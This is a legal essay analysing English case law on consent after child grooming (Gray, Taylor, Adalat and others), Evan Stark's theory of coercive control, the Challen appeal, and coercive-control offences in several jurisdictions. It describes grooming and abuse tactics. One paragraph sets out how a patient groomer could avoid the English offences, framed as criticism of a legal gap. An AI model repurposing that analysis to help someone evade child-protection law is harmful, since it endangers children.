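For now, teenage couples of similar age depend on the discretion of prosecutors and judges. The Crown Prosecution Service's policy is not to prosecute them if the sexual activity was truly mutual, and a judge can pass a sentence far below the maximum. But to apply that policy, a prosecutor has to decide whether the younger person really agreed, and the age limit was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

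Consent also matters in another part of the 2026 Act, which will require adults who work with children in England to report suspected child sex offences. There is an exception for some activity between children aged 13 or over, but the adult must be satisfied that those involved consented, under the same test of choice, freedom and capacity as in section 74. *Offences against Children*, a ministerial answer (Jones, 2026), cites a public inquiry's view that sexual activity between teenagers, such as kissing, may sometimes need different treatment. The exception is reasonable, but it requires a teacher or youth worker to make a judgement that juries find hard.

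A fixed age of consent can also protect too few people. A girl's understanding does not change overnight when she turns 16, and neither does a 50-year-old's influence over her. In November 2026 the British government said it would consider changing the age of consent after a woman publicly alleged that the comedian Russell Brand had raped her when she was 16 (Bates, 2026, *UK Government faces calls to stagger age of consent after Russell Brand*). Under a staggered age of consent, a 16-year-old could typically agree to sex with someone near her own age but not with a much older adult. The case prompted a similar debate in New Zealand, where the law professor Anna High (2026), in *Teenagers, adults and consent*, supports stronger protection but warns against a "knee-jerk reaction".

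A staggered age would fit the reason for the rule better than the present line because it would account for the age gap between the two people. But it would also create a new boundary, and some couples would miss it by a day or a month. Canada combines fixed ages with a more flexible rule. Its *Criminal Code* prohibits sexual activity with 16- and 17-year-olds in relationships of trust, authority, dependency or exploitation. A judge may infer exploitation from the age difference, the way the relationship developed and the older person's degree of control or influence. This could cover a private piano teacher, or a 50-year-old with no official role. The drawbacks are that people cannot always tell beforehand whether a relationship is legal, and the young person may have to give evidence about how it developed.

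For children under 16, the case for a fixed age limit is strong. An adult can easily comply by waiting, and a mistake about a child's willingness can do very serious harm. The case for a maximum sentence of life imprisonment without a close-in-age exemption is much weaker, because it is most likely to harm couples in which grooming is least likely. At 16 and 17, a fixed limit would take away choices the law now allows young people to make, so a rule about roles or exploitation is easier to defend than a general ban.

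A patient groomer can avoid committing any of the English offences described here. A man with no position of trust can befriend a girl of 14, send her nothing sexual and intend to wait until she is 16. He does not commit the section 15 offence by meeting her, because he intends nothing illegal at the meeting. If they have sex after she turns 16, the prosecution must prove that she did not consent, and the two years of friendship are evidence about whether her agreement was real.

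## Apparent and real consent after grooming

When someone was groomed before she turned 16, juries assess her agreement under section 74 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, using guidance that judges have developed in a series of appeals. Parliament has given juries no special test for such cases.

Most of those appeals concern girls who were under 16 for most or all of the relevant period, but prosecutors charged the men with rape, so consent was in dispute. In *R v C* and *R v Gray*, by contrast, the dispute was about sex after the complainant had reached the age of consent. If she consented to it, the defendant had usually committed no sexual offence.

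### A stepfather's control carried into adulthood

According to *R v AC* (2012), a case summary from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), the man in *R v C* faced 18 charges of sexual offences against his stepdaughter, covering the years when she was aged five to 25. He said that they had no sexual relationship before she was 16 and that she consented to the one that followed. Mental Health Law Online's *C v R* (2012) records a good deal of evidence of apparent consent after that age. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that the jury could find that this consent was apparent and not real, and that he knew it.

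Before the jurors could use the childhood allegations to interpret how she behaved as an adult, they had to be sure that he had engaged in sexual activity with her when she was a child, and that this both affected her and reflected his dominance over her. If they had disbelieved those allegations, they would have had little reason to question the evidence that she was willing.

The Crown Prosecution Service explains that prosecutors relied on the defendant's prolonged grooming of the woman as a child as the context for judging her apparent consent as an adult. They did not argue that he had groomed her as an adult, and they did not need to find a new threat or lie for each later occasion. That approach suits a relationship in which the control never lapsed. It would work less well if a woman had left home, lived independently for years and then gone back, because the childhood abuse would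 be weaker evidence of how free she was by then.

### Compliance that hides a lack of consent

The leading authority is *R v Ali and Ashraf* (2015). The prosecution alleged that the defendants had targeted girls and groomed them until they became sexually compliant, while the defence said there was clear evidence of actual consent. The court dismissed the first defendant's appeal against conviction and cut the second's sentence by four years, according to *R v Ali R v Ashraf*, a report in the barristers' magazine Counsel.

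Lord Justice Fulford explained how compliance can hide a lack of consent. Grooming may create what he called an "environment of dependency", in which a girl submits because her reliance on her abusers limits her freedom. It may also leave her confused about whether she is agreeing or merely going along, and that confusion can last into adulthood and affect what she tells the police and the court. He therefore held that prosecutors do not have to call a complainant to say that she did not consent, and can prove it from other evidence.

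Grooming does not automatically cancel consent. Fulford held that the jury should usually decide whether proper consent was given, unless the evidence clearly indicates that it was. Defendants rely on that exception when they argue, after the prosecution has presented its evidence, that there is "no case to answer" and the judge should stop the trial because no reasonable jury could convict.

Most of the later appeals are about whether a trial judge was right to refuse such a request. When the Court of Appeal upholds the refusal, it decides only that a jury could find a lack of consent. The reported cases also come from defendants whom juries convicted, since an acquitted defendant has nothing to appeal. These cases therefore cannot show how often juries conclude that a groomed complainant consented.

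### What the complainant in *Gray* believed

Stuart Gray, the man who claimed to be an angel, first had contact with the complainant when she was 11 or 12. Her devoutly religious parents had moved the family to a remote area and taught her at home, so she had met few other people. He told her that she and her sister were angels too, and that without his protection from the devil she would die at 23 years and three days. He said she could lose that protection if she hurt him or disobeyed his teaching.

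He began sexually abusing her when she was 13, but did not have full intercourse with her until she had turned 16 and moved into his home. Outsiders thought she was a lodger. She left when she was about 20 and went to the police in 2021. He admitted most of the child sexual offences but denied rape, saying that everything after her sixteenth birthday was consensual.

The trial judge was at first unsure that the prosecution could prove rape when she had never explicitly said no. Prosecutors then drew up a summary of the evidence of grooming, and he accepted that his concern was misplaced. That evidence included many of Gray's messages from the thousands the pair had exchanged since 2012. The jury also knew of his guilty pleas to sexual activity with a child.

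Under cross-examination, the complainant disagreed that the intercourse had been consensual, saying when asked why that she "wouldn't have been there" if she had not believed "the things he had made me believe". On appeal, Gray's barrister argued that there was no evidence that the complainant had not consented, and that her recorded police interview clearly showed proper consent. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in July 2025. It held that any conflict between the interview and her evidence in court was for the jury to resolve, and that the messages and guilty pleas were also evidence.

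Her answer is hard to reconcile with *BVA* if it means only that she would have refused had she known the truth, and a lie about being an angel would probably fail the close-connection test. But prosecutors in *Gray* said that the grooming had left her without the freedom to choose, rather than presenting the case as one of deception. On that view, the content of the lies matters because it limited the choices she believed she had. She believed that leaving would kill her, which made her less free to leave than a woman who wrongly believes that her boyfriend is rich.

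The judges in *Gray* did not discuss the deception cases, so they did not say when a lie takes away a person's freedom rather than merely persuading them. The best test seems to be whether the person feared what would happen if they refused. This test explains the result in *Gray* without treating every false declaration of love as evidence of rape.

### Seduction and the direction to the jury

Gray's barrister also criticised what the trial judge had told the jury about consent. The judge had listed ways in which a person might obtain sex, including gifts, alcohol, insincere compliments, false promises and "claims about being an Angel". He said that consent is not necessarily absent when a seduction succeeds by such methods. But jurors could take into account any evidence that someone had exploited a young and immature girl who might not understand the full significance of what she was doing.

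Much of this wording comes from *R v Robinson*, a 2011 appeal about a 12-year-old girl. Lord Justice Elias said that many seducers succeed through gifts, flattery and false promises, and that this alone does not establish a lack of consent. He thought this might be different if the girl was too young to understand fully what she was doing, especially if the evidence suggested that she had gone along with it rather than positively agreed.

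The direction was fair to Gray, because it told jurors that they could accept everything alleged about his methods and still acquit him of rape. His barrister objected that mentioning angels put the central part of the prosecution's case into legal guidance that should have been neutral, and that the judge should have asked whether the complainant was capable of consenting. The Court of Appeal replied that her capacity was not in issue. The jury had to decide whether she genuinely consented, and the judge could mention facts that might help them. The court called the judge's directions far from perfect but adequate.

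The prosecution of Gray was right not to argue that the complainant lacked capacity. If she had lacked it, she could not have consented to sex with anyone. The prosecution's case was about how Gray had influenced her choices, and it left open the possibility of her freely agreeing to a relationship with another man. *Ali* blurs this distinction by saying that grooming can subvert a person's "capacity to make free decisions", although section 74 treats freedom and capacity as separate conditions.

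It is less clear why wording devised for a 12-year-old should apply to a woman of 19, who would normally understand what sex involves. In *Gray*, the misunderstanding that mattered was about the woman's situation, because she thought she depended on the man for her life.

### Reasonable belief in consent

On reasonable belief, the Crown Prosecution Service asks first whether the man genuinely believed that the complainant consented and, if so, whether that belief was reasonable in all the circumstances, including any steps he took to find out. Before the Act, a genuine belief was a defence even if it was unreasonable.

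Gray testified that the complainant "definitely consented". To support the claim that Gray believed he had her consent, his barrister used evidence, including text messages, that he had deliberately waited until she was 16 before having full intercourse with her. But waiting shows only that he knew the age of consent, not that he thought she was free to refuse. It fits equally well with a long plan to obtain her agreement by the time it would be legally useful to him.

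This part of the appeal was mainly about a written list of questions that the judge had given the jury. In the original version, he told jurors to acquit if they decided that Gray did not believe she consented, which was the reverse of the law. Neither barrister noticed the mistake, but the jurors did and sent the judge a note, and he corrected the list. The corrected list still included the question "was the defendant's belief reasonable?", although the prosecution has to make the jury sure that the belief was unreasonable.

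The Court of Appeal accepted that the wording could have been better but upheld the convictions. It reasoned that a belief is either reasonable or not, and that a defendant gets the benefit of any doubt. That is true, but the question on the list did not remind jurors of it, so they had to rely on the general directions on the burden of proof. Their note was some evidence that they had understood their task.

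The judges also saw some force in a prosecution argument. Jurors would have considered whether Gray reasonably believed the complainant consented only if they were already sure that she did not genuinely consent. To be sure of that, they must have accepted that he had groomed her for years until she depended on him completely. They must therefore have concluded that he created the dependence deliberately, and it would then have been "irrational" to find that he reasonably believed in her consent.

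A jury could be sure that a woman was not free without being sure that the man had planned it, for example if he sincerely believed his own religious claims. Even then, his belief that she consented would probably be unreasonable. He would know that she expected to die without him, because he had told her she would, and a reasonable person who knew that would not assume from her agreement that she consented. A man's knowledge of the other person's dependence is therefore a firmer basis for finding his belief unreasonable than an intention to create that dependence.

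The judges in *Gray* used the argument as one reason for thinking that an imperfect list of questions had not misled the jury. They did not rule that a groomer can never have this defence. For most defendants who did the grooming themselves, though, the practical effect is severe, because the evidence that defeats consent will usually defeat the belief as well.

### Grooming by other people

The two questions can have different answers when somebody else did the grooming. In the Court of Appeal case *Rex v Sajid Adalat* (2022), several men had sexually exploited the complainant from when she was about 13. She had an unhappy home life, and they offered her friendship, alcohol and cannabis. Adalat, who was 32 or 33, had sex with her in a car when she was 15 or 16. The prosecution did not claim that he had groomed her, and he said he knew nothing of what the others had done.

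She told the police that the sex with Adalat was consensual, and agreed in court that it was "fully consensual" and that she liked him. She also said that none of the men who had abused her had raped her, because she had never struggled or said no. The judges regarded this as a misunderstanding of consent. They refused Adalat permission to appeal, and his seven-year sentence stood.

The judges held that grooming by other men was relevant to whether the complainant consented, because getting into cars with adults and submitting to sex had become normal to her. Whether Adalat knew about the grooming was relevant only to his belief that she consented. In assessing that belief, the jury could consider that he knew he was about twice her age, had no existing relationship with her and had taken no steps to check that she was willing. He chose not to give evidence, and the jury could hold that against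 him, although not as the main reason for convicting him.

This is a sensible division. Whether a girl was free to choose does not depend on which man took away her freedom. But it would be unfair to convict someone because of a history he had no reason to suspect. A boy her own age who met her later, knew nothing about the abuse and asked whether she wanted to have sex might well have reasonably believed she consented, even if a jury decided that she had not.

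### Complainants who insist that they consented

The complainant in the Court of Appeal case *Regina v David Taylor* (2022) did not regard herself as a victim of rape. At the age of eight she had gone to a boarding school for children with behavioural problems, where Taylor was a teacher and later deputy head. She said that he began to kiss and touch her sexually when she was about 14, and then had intercourse with her at least ten times before she left at 16. Giving her account at 42, she said "It was all consensual". She told the jury that she had said yes and knew what she was doing. Taylor denied any sexual activity.

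The jury convicted him of rape, among other offences, and the appeal court upheld the conviction. The trial judge had pointed out that he was 26 years older than the complainant, lived at the school and was responsible for her care. He had started the sexual contact and would summon her. Two other girls described similar approaches. The complainant had little family support, and the judge thought that a child in that position may accept abuse in return for affection.

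Taylor's barrister argued that there was no evidence of grooming, and that prosecutors had to prove both that Taylor had groomed the girl and that the grooming had affected her ability to understand her decisions. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The judges said that grooming is an imprecise term, and that the jury could find there was no true consent without first deciding that Taylor's conduct was grooming. The jury had to look at the evidence as a whole.

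This keeps the unsettled argument about how to define grooming out of the courtroom, but it leaves jurors with less guidance. Jurors who do not have to find that grooming occurred must decide directly whether a girl's agreement was genuine, and the statute does not specify how much pressure or dependence is too much.

The same judges accepted that a complainant's own statement is weighty evidence, but added that an abuser may cause his victim both to go along with something and to think of this as consent. They called the complainant's remark that she was young and it should not have happened, but that she had never said no, a "telling indication" that her abuser had distorted her understanding.

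This is the weakest part of a generally persuasive judgment. A woman might say the same thing even if she had willingly had sex with a teacher at 15 and later came to think, correctly, that the law should forbid it. The age gap, Taylor's authority over her and the evidence of the other girls were much better reasons for leaving the case to the jury.

If a complainant's agreement can result from grooming, a defendant may reasonably ask what evidence could ever show that she really consented. The Court of Appeal said that a judge may sometimes have to stop a trial because her statement that she consented is so clear that no jury could properly reject it, but that such cases will be comparatively rare. In *R v Tahir Yasin & Ors* (2026), a Court of Appeal case, the trial judge had noted that counsel had shown him no authority that approved stopping a grooming trial for that reason.

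Yasin's barrister had an unusually good argument for stopping the trial. The complainant said that at her first encounter with Yasin she had refused one sexual act and agreed to another, which looks like a choice. The barrister also argued that the evidence did not show that Yasin himself had groomed her. The judge replied that somebody had groomed her by the time of the alleged offences, and that he did not need to decide who.

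The appeal judges did not treat her selective refusal as decisive. They said the picture was far more complex than counsel had suggested, and that consent requires an understanding of the particular person, time and place. A girl may feel able to refuse one act but not sex altogether, so her refusal is only some evidence of freedom. The jury had convicted Yasin of eight rapes, and he received a 13-year sentence.

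Baber Hussain made a similar argument in the Court of Appeal case *R v Hassan Syed Basharat & Anor* (2024). The complainant was 14 or 15 when they met, and said that he kept seeing her after he found out her true age. His trial barrister argued that because she agreed to vaginal sex, she must also have consented to the oral sex before it. The trial judge left the question to the jury because there was evidence that Hussain had groomed her, given her alcohol and behaved in a controlling way. She said that he had once taken her phone.

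Hussain complained on appeal that the judge should have reminded jurors of the relatively small age gap, the complainant's willingness to be in a relationship and her lie about her age. The appeal judges refused him permission to appeal, saying the directions on consent were thorough. *Basharat* is a less clear example of cultivated agreement than *Taylor*, because the complainant also described an occasion when she asked Hussain to stop and he did not. His co-defendant Basharat said the complainant had identified the wrong man, so consent was not the issue in his appeal.

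### The facts that counted

The Crown Prosecution Service gives prosecutors a list of matters to consider in cases of child sexual exploitation. It includes the complainant's age and maturity, the history of the relationship, any vulnerability, gifts and compliments, drink and drugs, threats, and emotional control. Judges have found the following facts useful when deciding whether a jury could reject apparent consent:

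- The defendant had sexually abused the complainant as a child, as in *R v C* and *Gray*, so jurors could see her later agreement as a continuation of the abuse.
- She had little support outside the relationship. The girl in *Taylor* lived at the school, and the one in *Yasin* spent most of her time in local authority homes.
- He had power over her because of his age or his role, most obviously in *Taylor*.
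- He controlled her behaviour in other ways. Besides *R v C* and *Basharat*, this was a feature of *Adalat*, where he told her to stand up and wave when he drove past her house.
- Men gave her alcohol or drugs, as in *Yasin* and *Basharat*, even if she was not too intoxicated to choose.
- Abuse had made sex with adults seem normal to her, which the judges stressed in *Adalat*.
- Messages or other witnesses supported the account of how he had treated her. In *Gray* the messages covered many years, and in *Taylor* other girls described similar behaviour.
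- She gave a reason for going along with it other than wanting to, such as the beliefs described in *Gray* or the pressure described in *Yasin*.

Gifts and compliments had little influence on these judgments. This is reassuring because charm and rewards were poor at distinguishing abusers from other adults in the survey by Jeglic and colleagues.

Gray was also convicted of controlling or coercive behaviour, a separate offence under a 2015 statute, for the period after the complainant moved in, when the judges said he was exerting control over "every aspect of her day to day living". He had persuaded her to perform sex acts online for money and to give him some of what she earned. The Court of Appeal did not rely on the coercive control verdict when it upheld the rape convictions, but it treated the exploitation for money as one reason why a sentence with a 20-year custodial term was not excessive.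 *Sexual Offences* (2025), a comment on *Gray* in the *Criminal Law Review*, focuses on the procedural questions of how much evidence of a lack of consent a jury needs and how clear a judge's directions must be.

Canada makes it an offence to engage in sexual activity with a 16- or 17-year-old in a relationship of dependency or exploitation. That offence could have covered part of Gray's conduct, whether or not the complainant's agreement was real. England's position-of-trust offences could not, because Gray held no listed position in relation to her. The Canadian offence would have stopped applying when she turned 18, even though her beliefs and her dependence on him had not changed.

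In all of these English cases, the grooming began when the complainant was a child. The judges repeatedly mention youth and immaturity, and *R v C* depends on what happened in childhood. A man who first set out to make a woman dependent on him when she was 30 could argue that he was no more than the seducer Lord Justice Elias described. Prosecutors could answer that section 74 requires freedom at any age, and that a woman of 30 who believes she will die without a man is no freer than a woman of 19 who believes it. The argument is sound, but prosecutors could not support it with the fact English judges have relied on most, that the grooming began in childhood.

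## Evan Stark's concept of coercive control

In the English cases on apparent consent, the abuse began when the complainant was a child. Evan Stark, an American sociologist and forensic social worker who died in 2024, wrote the most influential account of how one adult comes to dominate another. He helped found one of the first shelters for battered women in the United States and later gave expert evidence in court. In his book *Coercive Control* (2007, second edition 2023), he argues that most women who seek help with an abusive partner have lost their freedom, and that the law overlooks this because police and judges look for injuries.

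### Coercion, control and entrapment

Stark defines coercion as the use of force or threats to make a person do something or stop her from doing it. Control works indirectly, by depriving the abuser's partner of what she needs to act on her own, exploiting what she has, and laying down rules for how she lives. A man who says he will hit his partner if she visits her sister is coercing her. If he keeps her wages and the car keys, he is controlling her, because she cannot easily make the visit even if he never threatens her. Stark and Hester (2019), in a review article also titled *Coercive Control*, write that coercion and control together produce a "condition of unfreedom" that the victim experiences as entrapment.

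The legal scholar Cassandra Wiener gives an example in *Defining Coercive Control in Law* (2024). A support worker told her about a client whose husband had nearly strangled her with a bathroom towel on their honeymoon. He was not violent again in the next six years. Whenever there was tension, he fetched a towel and put it on the table, and she gave in, which would have looked to a visitor like agreement.

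Stark (2010) divides the abuser's tactics into violence, intimidation, isolation and control. He links violence to the right to security, intimidation to dignity, isolation to autonomy, and control to liberty. He therefore calls coercive control a liberty crime, closer to kidnapping than to assault. In his view, what a man does to a woman matters less than what he prevents her from doing for herself.

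Stark's argument is partly about evidence. He estimates that well over 90% of domestic assaults cause no injury, so a court that considers them one at a time will find most of them minor. He also estimates that 60% to 80% of the women who seek help face several non-violent tactics as well as assault. If he is right, the law deals only with the assaults, which are the less important part of what happened to these women, and it deals with each one separately.

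Stark told an interviewer that the comparison with hostages is "by no means perfect". One difference matters for the law on consent. A hostage never agreed to live with the kidnapper, whereas a victim of coercive control has often chosen her partner, may love him, and has usually agreed to many things during the relationship.

### Rules that the victim accepted

Much of the control Stark describes concerns housework, clothes, food, money, sex and contact with other people. Some of his clients had to answer the phone by the third ring, record every penny they spent, or vacuum until the lines showed in the carpet. Each rule came with an unspoken "or else". *California Court Grants Restraining Order Based on Coercive Control*, published in Ms. Magazine, describes a case in which the husband had written hundreds of pages of rules and held nightly meetings to enforce them.

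A woman may agree to such a rule or ask for it. The clearest example is the case of Arlene and John, which the blog post *Coercive Control, Safety Zones, and Search and Destroy Missions* (2016) quotes at length from Stark's book. John was a successful building contractor in Iowa who physically abused his wife, Arlene. He had a lavish home office, while the stuffing was coming out of the family's couch. Once, when he had $70,000 in his account, Arlene had to sell mathematics textbooks to buy milk. She taught their five children at home and was a leader in the state's homeschooling movement. The movement and her church gave her friends and a sense of competence.

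When the eldest son left for college, John announced that the other children would go to public school. He also made the family leave the church. After Arlene pleaded with him, he agreed to let her keep teaching the children at home. In return, she had to give up her leadership position, stop going to homeschooling meetings, and finish all the housework by five o'clock so she could devote the evening to him.

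She accepted. To keep to the terms, she tried to get the children to help with the housework. This led to frequent fights with them, and she became depressed. A psychologist who evaluated the family emphasised the fights and the depression when he recommended that John get custody.

Stark calls this a "coerced agreement". John threatened to take away something Arlene already had, then let her keep it in exchange for giving up her remaining contact with people who might have supported her. Without the threat, he could not have demanded anything for it. The terms were very hard to keep, and her failure to keep them became evidence against her. The agreement looked like a compromise because she got something she wanted and he gave way on the schooling. A court that asked only whether she had agreed to give up the meetings would have had to answer yes.

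Stark chose this case to illustrate his theory, and he tells it from Arlene's side. It shows how a rule the victim has accepted can increase the abuser's control, but cases from an expert witness's files cannot show how often this happens.

A victim can accept an abuser's rule and still resist. Stark describes a woman he calls Laura, whose partner had rules about how she made the bed. She guessed the height of the bedspread from the floor when she was supposed to measure it, and left specks of dust under a chair to see if he would notice. Stark calls such small areas of independence "safety zones". For another woman, Arlene, the safety zone was the homeschooling movement. He says that abusers search for these zones and destroy them.

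### Earlier sources of the idea

In *Trauma and Recovery* (1992), the psychiatrist Judith Herman used the term "coercive control" for the relationship between captor and captive, whether the captive was a hostage, a cult member or a battered woman. Her use predates Stark's, although *Coercive Control Legislation*, a note in the California Law Review, credits him with coining the term. In a commentary that Post (2010) reproduces in *NEW Coercive Control*, Stark says that psychologists in the late 1970s and 1980s compared battered women's experiences with brainwashing and with the "coercive persuasion" of captives.

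Stark also drew on feminist research into power within marriage. *Criminalisation of Coercive Control* (Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer, 2020) traces the concept to work by the sociologists Rebecca and Russell Dobash in 1979 and the activist Susan Schechter in 1982. In the 1980s, campaigners in Duluth, Minnesota, created the Power and Control Wheel, a diagram that places isolation, economic control and emotional abuse alongside violence. Stark's main addition was to treat the loss of liberty as the central wrong and violence as one way to cause it.

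### Compliance as a sensible response

Lawyers defending abused women who had killed their partners used to rely mainly on battered woman syndrome, a psychological condition that repeated violence is supposed to cause. Stark (1995), in *Re-Presenting Woman Battering*, called this account reductionist and potentially demeaning. He later pointed out that only a small proportion of abused women develop such syndromes. In his view, women whose partners control them are like hostages and prisoners of war, who lack the opportunity to escape, "not the will to do so".

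Stark describes an exercise that Sarah Buel, a former prosecutor, used with judges. She had them hand over their wallets, car keys and other belongings, then asked them to reconsider their belief that a victim should "just leave".

On this account, a woman who complies may be thinking clearly. One survivor told Wiener that she had learned to read the warning signs, and would adapt things and almost appease her partner to keep the children safe. Her agreement was a real decision, and perhaps the best one open to her. But he had arranged her options, so her agreement is poor evidence of what she would have chosen had she been free to refuse.

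Grooming mainly shapes a person's beliefs and attachments. A groomed girl may want to please the man and see nothing to escape from, whereas Arlene knew what she was losing and pleaded to keep it. A court judging a groomed person's agreement has to ask how she came to want what she agreed to. In a case of coercive control, the court can learn more by asking what would have happened if the victim had said no.

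The two overlap because isolation affects beliefs as well as opportunities. A woman who sees nobody else has little to compare with her partner's account of her. Advisers told Wiener that some clients largely believed what their partners had said about them, and blamed themselves so completely that they found it hard to see the man as guilty of a crime. *The Measurement of Domestic Abuse* cites Herman, who includes "intermittent reward" among the experiences that abused women share with hostages. Occasional kindness from the person who controls everything else can create attachment as well as obedience.

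Stuart Gray, the man who claimed to be an angel, used both methods. The girl's false belief that she would die without him served as the threat.

### Defining and measuring it

Researchers do not agree on what counts as coercive control. A 2017 review by Hamberger, Larsen and Lehrner found 22 ways of defining or measuring it, with some agreement on three features: the abuser acts intentionally, the victim experiences the control as negative, and the abuser gets his way through a credible threat (reported in Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon, 2019, *The Criminalisation of Coercive Control*). The Australian Institute of Family Studies (AIFS) adds that some studies use a general measure of domestic violence and treat coercive control as another name for psychological abuse. Stark instead treats it as the context in which all the abuse, including the violence, takes place.

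What a study measures greatly affects how many victims it finds. *Coercive Control Legislation* describes a 2010 study of 976 women in Arizona whom courts had ordered to attend custody mediation. Of the 808 who reported little or no physical abuse, 452 reported moderate or high coercive control, and a study of violence alone would have missed them. Of the 82 who reported high physical abuse, 78 also reported moderate or high control.

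The note also says that most of the women who had experienced forced sex, threats to their lives or escalating violence reported little or no physical abuse overall. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because more than four-fifths of all the women in the study also reported little or no physical abuse. Stronger evidence is that the vast majority of the women who had experienced forced sex, threats or escalating violence reported moderate or high control, compared with between half and two-thirds of the whole sample. The women in the study were parents in court-ordered mediation, who are likely to have worse relationships than most people.

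The requirement that the victim experience the control as negative is a problem when the abuser has cultivated the victim's agreement. Suppose a man decides whom his wife may see and takes her wages, and she has come to regard this as loving care. Under this requirement, his conduct is not coercive control, and the more completely he persuades her, the less of it the law covers.

Stark rejects this conclusion. He says many deprivations create an objective state of dependence "independently of how a victim processes the abuse psychologically". A woman with no money, car or friends cannot leave easily, whether or not she resents her situation.

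However, a test that ignored her view would also cover many contented couples in which one person manages the money or gives up a career. Stark and Hester describe research on 147 divorcing mothers which found that most of the control they reported was "constraint through commitment", in which one or both partners limited themselves or each other to keep the marriage going and raise children conventionally. A minority described "constraint through force", in which husbands used the same conventions to take away their wives' liberty, though the two arrangements could look alike from outside.

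A better test is whether she could stop complying without serious loss. A woman who leaves the finances to her husband because she hates paperwork can ask for her bank card back and get it. Her contentment is evidence that she is free, but not proof, because a woman who would lose her home or her children by asking may also say she is content. A contented person seldom tests what would happen if she refused, so outsiders may have to rely on how her partner reacted to small refusals in the past.

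Some cases would still fall outside Stark's concept. If a man wins a woman's obedience purely through devotion, without threats or deprivation, she could refuse him and face only his disappointment. It is hard to call her trapped, even though he may have cultivated her agreement.

### The dispute over sexual inequality

Stark describes coercive control as something men do to women, as his book's subtitle, *How Men Entrap Women in Personal Life*, suggests. He argues that as women gained rights and incomes, men found it harder to keep them obedient through violence alone, so many began to build what he calls a "patriarchy in miniature" at home. Their control centres on cooking, cleaning, childcare and sex because women are already expected to do these things for men. That expectation also makes the control hard for outsiders to see.

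Stark accepts that many women assault their partners, but he says that most of this violence occurs in fights between relative equals. He also says that, outside prisons and similar institutions, men experience nothing comparable to women's entrapment.

Critics have objected to the feminist model mainly on behalf of same-sex couples, and some call it "heterosexist". Stark and Hester discuss a study of 184 gay men and lesbians in which men and women were equally likely to use coercive control. Hester and Catherine Donovan, whose research included a survey of 746 LGBT people in the United Kingdom, found that people experienced coercive control similarly in gay and lesbian relationships. Male abusers more often used physical violence, and female abusers more often used emotional abuse.

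Stark replied that he expected sexual inequality to shape abuse in all relationships to some extent, but that too little was known about LGBT couples to say how. In *Rethinking Coercive Control* (2009), his answer to commentators on the book, he argued that abuse and sexual inequality were so closely connected that campaigners against abuse should openly support the feminist agenda.

Stark may well be right that inequality between the sexes explains why men coercively control women so often and why others fail to notice. Women can also control a partner, as the same-sex studies show, although those studies do not show that women control men as often as men control women. Early research on lesbian couples by the sociologist Claire Renzetti found that the abuse was worse where the difference in power between the partners was greater. This suggests that an abuser can exploit many kinds of inequality,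 including differences in money or immigration status.

Stark's drafting supports this broader reading. According to Wiener, Stark wrote the descriptions of controlling and coercive behaviour in the British government's 2012 working definition of domestic abuse. They refer to making "a person" subordinate or dependent, and the government applied them regardless of gender. The English offence created in 2015 is also gender-neutral, which Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon regard as a significant departure from Stark's theory.

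### Sally Challen's appeal

Stark's best-known appearance in an English court was at the Court of Appeal in *Regina v Georgina Sarah Anne Louise Challen* (2019). Challen, known as Sally, met her husband Richard when she was 15 and he was 22. In August 2010 she killed him with at least 20 blows from a hammer, and a jury convicted her of murder in 2011. The prosecution described her as a jealous wife obsessed with his contact with other women.

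On appeal, her barrister argued that the jury had heard about an unhappy marriage when it should have heard about abuse and entrapment. The argument relied on allegations of rape, intimidation, financial control and isolation. Stark told the judges that abusers get victims to comply by frightening them and denying them the resources they need to refuse or escape.

The judges allowed the appeal and quashed Challen's conviction because a psychiatrist, Gwen Adshead, had since diagnosed her with a borderline personality disorder and a severe mood disorder. They declined to receive Stark's evidence, since Adshead could explain how control might affect someone with those disorders. Lady Justice Hallett said that coercive control "as such is not a defence to murder". It was relevant only to two partial defences, provocation and diminished responsibility, which reduce murder to manslaughter. The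 judges were not persuaded that the theory of coercive control alone would have given Challen a ground of appeal, and they expressed no view on whether she had been a victim of it.

The judges ordered a retrial, but in June 2019 prosecutors accepted Challen's guilty plea to manslaughter on grounds of diminished responsibility. The Solicitors Journal reports a sentence of nine years and four months. Wiener reports 14 years, which is probably the figure before the usual one-third reduction for a guilty plea. Challen had already served long enough to be released immediately.

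Challen's lawyers say in Counsel's *Coercive control post Challen* that they asked the court to consider "social and personal entrapment", where earlier cases had relied on battered woman syndrome. She won on a psychiatric diagnosis, the kind of explanation Stark had spent decades trying to replace. Wiener finds the judgment disappointing in many ways, but thinks it leaves some room for coercive control to support the partial defences.

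The case also involved an agreement, and no court had to explain why Challen made it. She had left her husband in 2009, bought a home nearby with an inheritance and begun divorce proceedings. In June 2010 he agreed to reconcile if she accepted a post-nuptial agreement on terms that were bad for her. A solicitor advised caution, but she agreed anyway.

Stark's account of entrapment does not easily explain that decision. She had a home, a job and a lawyer, and she was the one secretly checking her husband's messages. Stark would answer that control can continue after a couple separates, and her two sons, her cousin and two friends had described a marriage run on Richard's terms. But the reason she gave the police was that she could not live without him. If Richard had cultivated her agreement, he had probably done so through an attachment that began when she was 15. That is closer to grooming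 than to the calculations of a hostage.

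## The coercive control offences, element by element

Inflicting coercive control has been a crime in England and Wales since 29 December 2015, under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, though being subjected to it is not a defence to murder, as *Challen* confirmed. Scotland created a wider offence in 2018. In New South Wales, the *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Coercive Control) Act 2022* added the offence to the Crimes Act as section 54D, which took effect on 1 July 2024.

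California's *Senate Bill No. 1141* (2020) added coercive control to a civil law, section 6320 of the state's Family Code, which lets a judge make a restraining order against an abusive partner or relative. California was the second American state to pass such a law, after Hawaii, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Coercive control and the 2020 amendments to the DVPA*.

Absence of consent is not an element of any of these offences, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the victim objected. Her agreement alone does not acquit the defendant, but it can still matter as evidence, and how much it matters depends on how each law is drafted.

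| | England and Wales, section 76 | Scotland, 2018 Act | New South Wales, section 54D | California, section 6320 (civil) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern required | Repeated or continuous controlling or coercive behaviour | Abusive behaviour on at least two occasions | Repeated or continuous abusive behaviour | A pattern of behaviour |
| Relationship | Partners, ex-partners, relatives, parents of the same child | Partners and ex-partners | Partners and ex-partners; the accused must be an adult | Partners, ex-partners, close family, members of a household |
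| Effect on the victim | Fear of violence on at least two occasions, or serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts daily life | None need occur, but a reasonable person must think physical or psychological harm likely | None need occur, but a reasonable person must think fear of violence or serious disruption of daily life likely | Unreasonable interference with free will and personal liberty, as purpose or effect |
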